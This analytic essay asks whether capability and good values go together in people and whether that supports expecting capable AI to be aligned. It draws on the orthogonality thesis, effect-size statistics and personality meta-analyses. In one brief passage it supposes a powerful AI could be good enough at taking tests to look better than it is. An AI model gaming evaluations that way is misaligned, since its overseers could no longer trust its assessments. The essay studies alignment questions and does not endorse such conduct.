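# Do capability and good values go together in people, and does that tell us anything about AI alignment?

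## The argument and its terms

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals and conduct fit the interests of the people they affect. People often ask whether this problem will shrink by itself as the systems become more capable, and many answer by thinking about other people. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher wrote that we like to think wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, because that is how we see intelligent humans. He thought this expectation was unsafe. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, remarked in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that a stronger claim, that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally, is surprisingly common.

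Written out in full, the argument from people to machines has three premises:

1. Among people, the more capable have better values.
2. The link is strong in the cases that matter, which for AI means among the most capable and most powerful agents.
3. Whatever produces the link in people is also present in AI systems.

Conclusion: capable AI systems will probably be aligned.

Each later part of the report tests one of these premises. The parts on personality, values and conduct cover whether capability and good values are linked in people at all. The part on the most capable and most powerful people covers whether the link holds for them, and the parts on causes and on AI systems cover whether it carries over to machines. If any premise fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true for another reason, such as developers working hard to make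 their systems behave well.

### Capability and alignment

Capability is how well an agent can achieve its goals, whatever they are, so a competent poisoner counts as capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a similar way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Defining "capable" to include wisdom or kindness would make the first premise true by definition and therefore uninformative.

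Psychologists can't measure capability in people directly, so they mostly rely on intelligence tests. The usual stand-in for capability is general mental ability, which is what different intelligence tests measure in common. Some researchers use achievement or power instead, but these are rougher guides because they also depend on luck and family money.

Alignment is how far an agent's goals and conduct fit the interests of those it affects. "Good values" in the first premise is the everyday term for alignment in a person. Many AI researchers use "alignment" more narrowly. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) list three common targets: a human operator's instructions, the intentions behind them, and the operator's preferences. They also point out that all three can be unethical. A fraudster's loyal accountant does what his employer wants at the victims' expense,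 so a claim about alignment with an employer or a developer has to name that target.

### How strong a link would have to be

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together in a given population. At 1, the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at -1 they lie exactly on a falling one.

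Most people have no feel for what an r of 0.2 amounts to, so it helps to turn it into a bet. Pick two people at random and see which of them is more capable. How often is that person also the better aligned? Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the answer for two traits that jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution:

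chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Subtracting the second person's two scores from the first person's gives two differences, which also follow a normal distribution, centred on zero, with the same correlation r. The more capable person is also the better aligned exactly when both differences have the same sign. This happens half the time when r = 0, and the arcsine term (in radians) is the probability that a correlation adds.

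The chance that the more capable of two people is also the more aligned is about 53% at r = 0.1, 58% at 0.26, and 67% at 0.5. A person of above-average capability has the same chance of being above average in alignment. *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) uses the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40 in an old data set. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

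Psychologists call correlations of this size large. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) propose 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large, and warn that a reported 0.40 or more is likely to be a gross overestimate. For comparison, they cite correlations of 0.26 between sex and weight, with men weighing more, and 0.44 between height and weight among American adults. The statistician Jacob Cohen had earlier set the same three labels at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Funder and Ozer think Cohen's thresholds are too demanding, and they have some reason to, since one review of 708 pooled correlations in social and personality psychology found an average of 0.19.

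But a "large" correlation in this sense is a poor guide to any one individual. Using one trait to guess which of two random people ranks higher on another, we would need an r of about 0.95 to be right nine times in ten, and no correlation in the psychology of character is close to that.

Funder and Ozer defend small correlations on the grounds that their effects add up. A baseball player's skill correlates at only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a regular player bats some 550 times in a season, which is enough to make the good hitters easy to pick out. In the same way, a firm that hires thousands of people can profit from a weak predictor of honesty. A weak predictor is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether one particular AI system is aligned. Even a million copies of a model count as a single case for this purpose, because they share whatever values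 the model has.

A better defense of the argument is that the AI systems that worry people are far above average in capability, so the question isn't about a random pair. A modest correlation supports a stronger prediction about someone at the extreme than about someone near the middle. For a person three standard deviations above the mean in capability, roughly the top one in 740, simple arithmetic gives the following if the normal pattern holds that far out.

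| r | The more capable of a random pair is the better aligned | A top-1-in-740 person is above average in alignment | A top-1-in-740 person is in the worst-aligned tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 62% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.26 | 58% | 79% | 1.6% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 96% | under 0.1% |

An r of 0.26 is close to useless for comparing two strangers, but it would cut the risk of a really bad character at the top from one in ten to about one in sixty. That depends entirely on the link holding "all the way out there". If it flattens or reverses among the most able, the figures in the two right-hand columns no longer hold, so the second premise needs its own support.

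Even if the table is right, "above average in alignment" means better than a typical person. Whether that is good enough depends on how much power the agent has. Most of us would not give unchecked control of a country to someone picked at random from the better half of the population. A risk of one in sixty is also high for anything that cannot be undone.

### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not rule out

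The standard objection to this line of thought is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, go together with "more or less any final goal". His best-known illustration is an AI that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible and could be brilliant at getting them.

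The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to use. Some philosophers reject even the qualified thesis. They include certain moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants and that an intelligent enough agent would recognize and follow them.

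Even if the thesis is true, it is only a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and Armstrong says he is talking about "possible states". A correlation, however, depends on which agents actually exist and in what numbers. Height and weight have a correlation of 0.44, even though there are tall thin people, short heavy people and nearly every combination in between. In a joint normal distribution, two traits can have a correlation as high as 0.9 and every combination of them is still possible.

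The thesis by itself gives no reason to expect a correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with our values, but it does not follow that we should expect no correlation. Careful writers can easily slip from the first claim to the second. Gabriel and Ghazavi, for example, write that if the thesis is correct, then "we should not expect there to be any correlation" between the two. There may be other reasons to expect one, such as how developers build the systems, what data they train them on, and which systems they choose to release. Bostrom allows for this. He says that one can often predict an agent's goals despite the thesis, for example from what competent designers set out to build, or from the motives of a person whose brain has been copied into software.

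Armstrong's opening examples can lead to a similar mistake. He lists scientists of very different moral character, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, whom he counts among the few who did real evil. He takes the list as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect ethics. The list is good evidence against a correlation near 1 but hardly any evidence against one of 0.26. At 0.26, the more capable of two people is the morally worse one 42% of the time, so brilliant people of bad character would still be easy to find.

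If the thesis is true, we can't infer that a system has good goals just because it is very capable, since a capable system with terrible goals is also possible. An optimist has to say what would make capable systems with good goals more common than capable systems with bad ones, and then show that it operates in AI systems, which is the third premise. Armstrong draws the modest conclusion that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

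### Whether people really reason this way

They do, at least when a psychologist asks them. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. (To preregister a study is to put the plan on record before collecting the data, which makes it harder to fish for results afterwards.)

Participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In one study, the text said experts had assessed Tom or OmegaAI as either extremely high or very low in intelligence, and asked participants to suppose that the experts were entirely correct. Participants then rated how moral they expected him or it to be, from 1 to 7. They expected the intelligent agent to be more moral, whether man or machine. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the design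 did not explain. In a second study, a pill raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or a machine learning breakthrough did the same for OmegaAI. Expected morality again rose with intelligence, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for the man.

A more intelligent agent plausibly does know more about morality, so in their next studies Myers and Everett measured expected moral competence and moral motivation separately. They told participants to take "intelligence" strictly as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Moral competence covered knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining one's judgments. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. High intelligence raised expected competence a great deal (50% of the otherwise unexplained variation), but it also raised expected motivation (16%). When the intelligence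 boost came partway through, expected motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. In the last study, participants said directly how much the boost would change the agent, and they expected better motivation in both, by 0.92 and 0.89 standard deviations.

These effects are large, but some of their size probably comes from the study design. Participants learned almost nothing about the agent except its intelligence, so they had little else to base a moral rating on. Most of the comparisons were also between very low and very high intelligence, so part of the result may reflect doubts about unintelligent agents. Those doubts can't explain all of it, because in one pilot study the AI started out comparable to current models and participants still expected it to become more moral as its intelligence grew. The main samples came from the United Kingdom, and participants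 judged short written descriptions with nothing at stake in their answers. Myers and Everett also cite earlier work that suggests the opposite for people, in which readers associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality.

Participants did not conclude that clever AI is safe. Their trust in it rose, but their sense of danger rose in some studies, fell in others, and did not change in the rest. In the last study both rose, which is consistent because a powerful agent can be dangerous even if it probably means well.

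It is also unclear whether participants were reasoning from humans to machines. Someone who did so cautiously would expect the link to be weaker in an AI, because AI is less familiar, but in two of the studies it was stronger. The experiments show that people reach the conclusion, but not whether they reach it through anything like the three premises.

Myers and Everett call the inference a "moral illusion", which goes further than their data. Their experiments measured what people believe about intelligence and morality, and a common belief held for poor reasons can still be right. Most people would guess, without having seen any data, that the taller of two strangers is heavier, and they would usually be right. Myers and Everett grant that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a positive correlation in practice, and even that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral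 intuitions better, which they attribute to deliberate safety training. But a page later they make the same slip as Gabriel and Ghazavi, writing that, given the thesis, an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals.

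## Which correlation is meant, and when the question is worth asking

The first premise is that more capable people have better values. Testing it requires choosing which people to compare, and there are at least four ways to choose.

### Four comparisons

The most direct way to look for a correlation is to measure the capability and alignment of many people at one point in time and see whether the two go together. Nearly all the psychological evidence comes from this kind of comparison, as does the everyday impression that clever acquaintances are nicer.

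Another way to look for the correlation is to follow one person through life. Most adults can do far more than they could at the age of four, and they also hit people less often. This comparison holds genes and parents constant, but not age, and almost any two things that grow during childhood are correlated. A child's vocabulary rises with height, for example, though getting taller doesn't teach the child words. Schooling has a milder version of the same problem, since a school that teaches algebra usually also punishes bullying.

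One can also compare societies, or one society at two dates. Britain today is far more capable than Britain in 1700. It no longer trades in slaves, but it has nuclear weapons. Most of the added capability is in institutions and machines rather than in people's brains, and wealth, law and religion also changed over those three centuries.

The last comparison is between humans and natural selection, which favours inclusive genetic fitness, or success in passing on one's genes directly or through relatives. Humans are the most capable animals natural selection has produced, yet many use contraception. People who worry about AI often cite this as a case of a capable agent drifting away from what its training rewarded. But a single case can't show a correlation, and genetic fitness is not the same as anyone's welfare. For example, a woman who has no children and gives half her income to the poor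 is well aligned with the people around her despite being badly aligned with natural selection.

Most people want to use the human analogy to predict whether the next, more capable AI system will be better aligned than the last. That seems closer to comparing two generations, or one person at two ages, than to comparing two adults alive today. Unfortunately, we have good data only for the last of these comparisons.

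### How the sign can flip

The four comparisons can give opposite answers, even when every measurement is correct. Suppose researchers score three people from each of three generations in one country on capability and alignment, from 1 to 9. Each generation has better schools than the last, and bigger factories that do more damage to people abroad. But within each generation, the more capable people tend to be a bit more considerate.

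| Generation | Capability of the three people | Alignment, in the same order | r within the generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 9, 8 | 0.5 |
| Parents | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 6, 5 | 0.5 |
| Children | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 |

Within each generation, capability and alignment correlate at r = 0.5, which counts as large even by Cohen's stricter labels. But from one generation to the next, average capability rises from 2 to 5 to 8 while average alignment falls from 8 to 5 to 2, so the averages correlate at -1. For all nine people together, r is -0.85.

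That last figure comes from multiplying each person's distance from the average capability by their distance from the average alignment, then adding up the nine products. Differences within generations contribute +3 and differences between generations contribute -54, for a total of -51. Dividing that by 60, the largest total these scores allow, gives -0.85.

In two out of three pairs of people from the same generation, the more capable person is also the better aligned. In the 27 possible pairs from different generations, the more capable person is never the better aligned. A psychologist who tested only the youngest generation would find a strong positive link. If she used it to predict the next generation, she would expect those people to be the best aligned yet, and she would probably be wrong.

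Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can happen in the other direction too. The cleverest members of each generation could be the most selfish while better laws made every generation gentler than the last. So a negative correlation among living adults wouldn't prove pessimists right either. If a new AI system is more like a member of a new generation than like one more person, the correlation within a generation is the wrong one to use.

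### Weak and strong readings of the orthogonality thesis

When people compare the evidence about humans with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, they often end up arguing about whether there is anything to dispute. Critics complain that the thesis is too vague. They say that if it rules out only a perfect correlation between intelligence and good goals, it is extremely weak and uninteresting, since hardly anything in psychology correlates perfectly. Defenders reply that many people still needed to hear it. They keep meeting people who assume that a smart enough machine will understand what we meant, or will realize that killing us is wrong.

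Myers and Everett's participants expected better motives from a more intelligent agent, which gives the defenders some support. But the two assumptions the defenders complain about aren't equally bad. A very capable system probably would understand what its designers meant, but it's an open question whether it would care.

Some people make the opposite mistake and take the thesis to be much stronger than it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that go under the one name:

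- Almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so aligned AI is extremely unlikely.

Bostrom and Armstrong argued for the possibility claim, which gives almost no support to the other two. The essay also reports two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implies no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, with different wording, 10 of 13 picked options about what is possible. Both polls are weak evidence. Respondents to the first may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and an early comment under the second probably discouraged people from choosing the statistical answer. The essay's best guess, a very wide one, is that 20 to 80% of effective altruists who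 know the thesis take it to mean independence.

"Strong" has yet another meaning in this debate. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the former reference site Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. In the strong form, that agent also doesn't have to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, so the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Even the strong form is about how hard such a mind would be to design, not how often anyone will build one. *The Obliqueness Thesis* traces much of the confusion to the phrase "could in principle" in Bostrom's definition, which may mean only that a suitable agent exists in the mathematical sense.

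The question worth arguing about is whether capability and good values are correlated strongly enough that we can count on very capable systems to have decent values by default. Someone who says no is claiming more than that the correlation is imperfect, but less than that it doesn't exist. Two people can agree that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and still disagree completely about this question.

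If intelligence and good values do go together in people, optimists can fairly ask why anyone would expect no such link in machines. Some skeptics answer with an analogy to rockets, which doesn't explain the difference. The better answer is that people all have nearly the same kind of mind.

### People as a small region of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a map of every possible mind, on which all humans fit into "a tiny little dot" and "artificial intelligence" covers everything outside it. He says members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much, but thinks two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share the molecular machine ATP synthase. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* adds that all humans have the same cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus, and warns against thinking of AIs as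 a strange tribe with peculiar customs.

If that is right, a correlation between intelligence and kindness in people may only reflect how human minds happen to vary. It needn't hold among other possible minds.

The commenter Phil Goetz accepted that the space of possible minds is very large, but thought the petunia argument was invalid because ATP synthase is a building block, and very different things can share building blocks. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Another commenter wanted a reason to believe that the space of minds exists at all.

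Goetz is right about the petunia, but the more serious problem is that the size of the space of possible minds is not evidence against a correlation. Yudkowsky considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. Any claim about every one of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that at least one such mind exists has as many chances to be true. This is a good reason to distrust the statement that all intelligent minds are kind, but a correlation allows for exceptions.

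Developers don't pick AI systems at random from the trillion-bit minds, either. They build them on purpose and usually want them to be useful to somebody. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that engineers have an overwhelming desire not to wipe out the world, which could outweigh even great difficulty in making AI safe. In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a critic complains that the clearly true forms of the thesis distract from the interesting question of which part of the space we are actually dealing with. That seems right. The dot argument defeats an inference from people to all possible minds, but the human analogy only needs an inference from people to the systems that developers will really build. The third premise is about whether those systems resemble us in the ways that matter.

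Humans span a small range of ability as well as a small range of possible mind designs. *Plenty of Room Above Us* says the difference in intelligence between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that exceeds the best human in all or almost all tasks, so no human data set includes anyone as capable as the AIs people are worried about.

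A narrow range of ability also makes correlations smaller. Suppose that across a very wide range of minds, capability and alignment had a correlation of r, with a straight-line trend and equal scatter around it at every level. Now look only at a band where capability varies u times as much as it does over the whole range, with u less than 1. The trend and the scatter stay the same, and only the spread in capability shrinks, so the correlation inside the band is

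ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 1/4, this comes to 0.14. A weak correlation among people could therefore reflect a much stronger one across a wider range. It could equally be a local pattern that disappears or reverses outside the human range, and we can't tell which from data on people alone.

### When the answer is trivial

Some versions of the question can be answered without data, because some goals require ability just to have them. A person who doesn't know what a prime number is can't want to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. Mathematical ambition therefore correlates with mathematical ability, but this is no evidence about whether more able people are kinder.

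Very limited agents have few goals of any sort. A newborn wants milk, warmth and sleep, while her mother also wants a promotion, a clean river and forgiveness from her brother. Goals change with intelligence in this example, but mostly in number and complexity. Armstrong avoids this problem by limiting his version of the orthogonality thesis to agents of high intelligence.

People may also be too similar for the question to have an interesting answer. They have nearly the same brains, and almost all of them were raised and taught by other people. If their values hardly vary, capability has little to correlate with. For example, almost no one, however intelligent, would poison a stranger for ten dollars. Because this basic decency hardly varies with intelligence, it gives no reason to think that making an agent smarter would make it safer. Some of the comfort that people take from the human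 record probably comes from this decency rather than from any link between intelligence and good values.

To get an answer that bears on AI, we need four things:

1. The agents differ widely in ability, and even the least able can hold the goals in question.
2. They could do serious harm if they wanted to.
3. The measure of their values doesn't also measure their competence.
4. The claim names the party whose interests count.

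The condition about harm is needed because good conduct from a powerless agent may only reflect a lack of opportunity. Measures of values can also easily end up partly measuring competence. Fluent speakers have an advantage on a test that asks people to explain their moral judgments, and people who are good at avoiding detection are more likely to have a clean police record.

Naming a party matters because motivations have no natural order. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that to plot them against intelligence, one must first choose a ranking of values as the benchmark. The essay also distinguishes correlation from convergence, which means that more intelligent agents have more predictable motivations. Convergence alone isn't reassuring, because the most capable agents might all end up with the same terrible goal.

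### Four people to try this on

A hospital porter may be kind to everyone and have no say in how the hospital is run. He is well aligned with the patients' interests, and his kindness depends little on intellectual skill. But he has never been able to hurt people on a large scale, and we have no idea what he would do as health minister. Most people who answer questionnaires about their character have never had that kind of power either. Their answers can show whether capability and kindness go together in ordinary life, which is worth knowing, but they are little evidence about agents with real power.

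A gifted fraudster clearly harms the people whose money he takes, and their interests are obviously the ones that count, but his fraud is hard to measure. Suppose there are 1,000 able and 1,000 less able financial advisers, and 50 in each group cheat their clients. Investigators catch 30 of the less able cheats and only 10 of the able ones. Because undetected cheats are recorded as honest, the data show fraud by 3% of the less able and 1% of the able. Ability seems to make people honest, although the true rate in both groups is 5%.

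A loyal and talented engineer who writes software that lets a carmaker cheat on emissions tests is very well aligned with his employer but badly aligned with everybody who breathes the exhaust. His talent makes things worse for the public because better software keeps the cheating going for longer. Researchers who studied a hundred such engineers could find that capability correlates positively with alignment with the company and negatively with alignment with the public, using the same people and the same intelligence tests.

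Ability varies more over a child's development than it does between healthy adults. But a two-year-old who grabs a toy may not understand that the other child minds. If she shares it at six, she may have better motives, or she may just understand more. She becomes capable of serious harm only late in her development, when she can drive a car and tell a convincing lie. The result also depends on which party we consider, because a sixteen-year-old may obey her parents less than she did at eight and care more about strangers. The last few years are the most informative, but much of the growth in ability is over by then.

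### Whether the conditions ask too much

None of the four is a clean test, and a critic could object that hardly anyone would be. The people who can do harm on a very large scale are mostly heads of government, generals and owners of huge companies. There are few of them, hardly any have reliable intelligence scores, and the people who rate their characters usually have political opinions about them. If only such cases counted, we would have little to study except biographies, and a critic might well suspect that the conditions settle the argument by excluding the evidence.

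The best reply is that we take the conditions from the case we want to predict. A powerful AI system might be far more capable than any person and able to do enormous harm. It might also be good enough at taking tests to look better than it is, and its developer, its users and the public may want different things from it. Evidence from people who differ from such a system in one of these respects still counts, but the difference gives us a reason to give it less weight.

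Evidence with different gaps can also support the same conclusion. An experiment in which volunteers divide money with strangers measures generosity fairly cleanly, but only a few dollars are at stake. The history of rulers involves very high stakes but offers no clean measure of ability. If both supported the same conclusion, the case for it would be stronger than with either alone, provided they didn't share a weakness.

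The shortage of good cases should make both optimists and pessimists less confident. A link found among students and army recruits may or may not hold for people who command armies. People who cite Stalin against the link or Marcus Aurelius in its favour are relying on a handful of cases.

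## Intelligence, personality and moral values

Before psychologists had measurements, some expected well-adjusted people to be more intelligent than poorly adjusted ones, as Ackerman (2018) recounts in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*. Researchers now have almost a century of data to test this. In a typical study, a few hundred people take an intelligence test and fill in a questionnaire about their own character, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the two. Meta-analyses then average the results of many such studies.

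Most modern personality questionnaires follow the Big Five model, which divides personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness, which covers traits involved in getting along with others, comes closest to "good values". Many researchers divide it into compassion (concern for other people and willingness to help them) and politeness (considerate conduct and respect for social rules). A person can have one without the other, like a gruff nurse who sits up all night with a dying patient or a con man with beautiful manners. Compassion is more relevant to alignment because it concerns whether someone cares what happens to others.

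### The figure for compassion

The largest collection of results is in *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), by Stanek and Ones. They ran 3,543 meta-analyses relating 79 personality traits to 97 mental abilities, using research done between 1925 and 2013. Agreeableness as a whole was essentially uncorrelated with general mental ability (-0.01, across 375 samples and 329,621 people).

The reported correlation between intelligence and compassion is 0.26, from 17 samples and 357,568 people. This falls between "medium" and "large" on Funder and Ozer's scale, and seems to support the first premise of the human analogy.

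Unfortunately, about 99% of those people come from a single survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. Because it was so large, Stanek and Ones recalculated their results without it in an appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*. For compassion, that leaves 16 samples with 3,021 people, and the correlation falls from 0.26 to -0.01, with a 90% confidence interval of -0.08 to 0.06.

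Stanek and Ones weight each sample by its size. This makes sense if all the samples measure the same thing, since bigger samples are less noisy, but here they clearly don't. If each of the 17 samples had counted equally, the average would have been about 0.01 (taking -0.01 as typical of the 16 samples other than Project Talent). So the 0.26 comes almost entirely from Project Talent.

Project Talent still counts as evidence. Its sample was representative, and with 350,000 teenagers, its correlation of 0.26 can't be due to chance. The other samples average only 189 people each, but chance in those samples can't explain the gap either, because 0.26 is far above the top of their confidence interval. Something about the students or the questionnaire must be different.

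A narrower range of ability in the smaller studies wouldn't be enough to explain their results. They may have had one, as studies of university students often do. But if ability varied only 70% as much in the smaller samples, the formula for a restricted range given earlier implies that a correlation of 0.26 would shrink to about 0.19, not to zero.

It's more likely that the questionnaires measured different things. Project Talent's questionnaire is decades older than the Big Five, so Stanek and Ones had to decide which modern trait each of its scales belonged to. Adding the survey also raises their figure for industriousness, from 0.13 to 0.32. Abler students described themselves as both kinder and more hard-working. Being better at spotting the answers teachers like could explain at most part of this, because adding the survey also lowers the figure for cautiousness, from 0.03 to -0.08,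 and teachers presumably like caution too.

Stanek and Ones warn about a narrower trait they call order, roughly a liking for keeping things organized. Almost all of its positive links with acquired knowledge come from Project Talent, and they say it is hard to know whether a broader set of studies would show the same links. The warning applies at least as strongly to compassion. Even among the other 16 samples, the results varied a good deal. They estimate that the true correlation lies between -0.18 and 0.17 in the middle 80% of settings, so abler people may be slightly kinder in some groups and slightly less kind in others.

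Politeness has a correlation of 0.00 with general mental ability, again without Project Talent (15 samples, 7,747 people). It correlates negatively with narrower skills, at -0.12 with inductive reasoning (working out a rule from examples) and -0.16 with quantitative reasoning. Stanek and Ones suggest that good manners use up mental effort, or that able people can get what they want without them. Both ideas are speculative, and the -0.16 figure comes from only three samples totaling 72,068 people, so it may be another case of one huge data set dominating the average.

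### Four questionnaires compared

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, avoided most of the sorting problem by using only four well-known questionnaires. They had criticized an earlier thesis by Stanek for grouping scales from very different tests. Their meta-analysis covers 272 samples and 162,636 people. They also wrote to the researchers behind 198 articles, who had measured both personality and intelligence but had not reported the correlation between them. This matters because researchers may be less likely to publish a correlation of zero.

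The table gives their results for the traits closest to caring about others. These are observed correlations, with no correction for measurement error.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Samples | People | r with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Three Big Five questionnaires | 196 | 109,984 | 0.00 |
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | 10 | 3,044 | 0.10 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory-2 | 4 | 1,477 | 0.01 |
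| Altruism | NEO | 26 | 28,635 | -0.07 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | 26 | 28,635 | -0.05 |
| Honesty-humility | HEXACO | 23 | 32,165 | 0.02 |
| Altruism | HEXACO | 11 | 29,659 | -0.01 |

The HEXACO model adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to its version of the Big Five. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, so it is probably the best of these scales for predicting whether someone would cheat you. Of the four parts, only lack of greed had a correlation with intelligence distinguishable from zero, and it was just 0.06.

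The estimate of 0.10 for compassion (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18) could support optimism, while the estimate of -0.07 for altruism, which comes from nine times as many people, could support pessimism. Both scales are supposed to measure something like kindness, yet their results differ by 0.17, which is more than either differs from zero. Because the answer depends this much on the wording of the questionnaire, it would be a mistake to draw conclusions from one scale.

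The zero correlation between agreeableness and intelligence does not seem to hide a real link. Women described themselves as more agreeable than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation, and men scored slightly higher on the intelligence tests in these samples (though most reviews find no sex difference in general intelligence). Together, these differences would lower the overall correlation. But when Anglim and colleagues controlled for sex, the correlation rose by only 0.02, and controlling for age made no material difference. They also found minimal evidence of curved relationships, such as agreeableness rising with intelligence up to some point and then falling.

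More intelligent people tend to score higher on some traits that many readers will consider good. In the same meta-analysis, intelligence correlated at 0.17 with openness and at 0.16 with one part of it, openness to values, which reflects liberal and unconventional views. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.22 with tolerance, excluding Project Talent and correcting for measurement error (37 samples, 18,214 people). But a person can tolerate how their neighbours live and still not help them in an emergency.

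### Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy

If ability came with good values, we would expect more capable people to score lower on the dark triad traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness, often with recklessness). The brilliant villains in fiction suggest that they would score higher.

The data don't support either prediction well. Without Project Talent, Stanek and Ones report correlations with general mental ability of 0.01 for Machiavellianism (17 samples, 3,247 people) and 0.03 for narcissism (15 samples, 8,609 people). They don't report psychopathy separately, but among related traits the correlation is 0.00 for lack of aggression, 0.01 for self-control and -0.11 for a combined trait of grandiosity and intimidation. The last result suggests that bullies may be slightly less able than other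 people, though it rests on only eight samples. These traits are weak substitutes for a measure of psychopathy, since someone can be calm and self-controlled but have no conscience.

The results for narrower abilities are harder to interpret. People who were better at inductive reasoning were a little more Machiavellian, with a correlation of 0.13 (4 samples, 72,153 people). But they also described themselves as a little less manipulative on other scales, with a correlation of 0.08 (132 samples, 123,436 people). Machiavellianism is mostly manipulativeness, so these correlations can't both reflect how reasoning ability relates to manipulativeness in general. The scales or the samples must differ enough to outweigh the effect itself.

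### Moral foundations and moral values

Personality questionnaires mostly measure what people are like. Two studies looked instead at what people think is right or what matters to them, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Zakharin and Bates (2025) studied 1,320 people using moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments grow out of several basic concerns, or foundations, including care for those who suffer, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. More intelligent people endorsed all six foundations less strongly. An Australian study of over 15,000 adults used two values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, benevolence (concern for the people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). It found that more intelligent people placed more value on both.

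The findings that more able people care more about others and that they care less can both be true, because researchers score answers in two ways. Questionnaires on moral foundations normally use absolute ratings, so someone who is lukewarm about everything gets low scores on everything. Researchers who study Schwartz's values usually subtract each person's average rating first, so the score shows how much the person values benevolence compared with other things. Here are two invented people who rate four moral concerns from 1 to 5.

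| | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average | Care minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able person | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| More able person | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

The same answers show the abler person caring less when they are scored as absolute ratings and more when they are scored as relative priorities. Relative scores also have to balance out, so if abler people are less attached to tradition and obedience, their scores for everything else go up automatically, even if they are no kinder than anyone else.

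Differences between the samples could also contribute. The two groups may differ in age, education or politics, and *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review of research since 1941, criticizes how researchers in this field have chosen participants and measured intelligence. Chance is a less likely explanation. With 1,320 people, any correlation beyond about 0.05 in either direction is statistically distinguishable from zero, and with 15,000 people the threshold is under 0.02. A link in the Australian study can therefore be statistically significant and still be far too small to matter.

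The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, either. People endorse a moral foundation by agreeing with fairly sweeping moral statements, and an able person may hold back because she can think of exceptions. That would make her less dogmatic but not less caring. Of the foundations named above, only care is plainly about other people's interests. Weaker endorsement of care among abler people therefore counts against the first premise, but weaker loyalty would not, because loyalty can work against the public, as it did with the carmaker's engineer.

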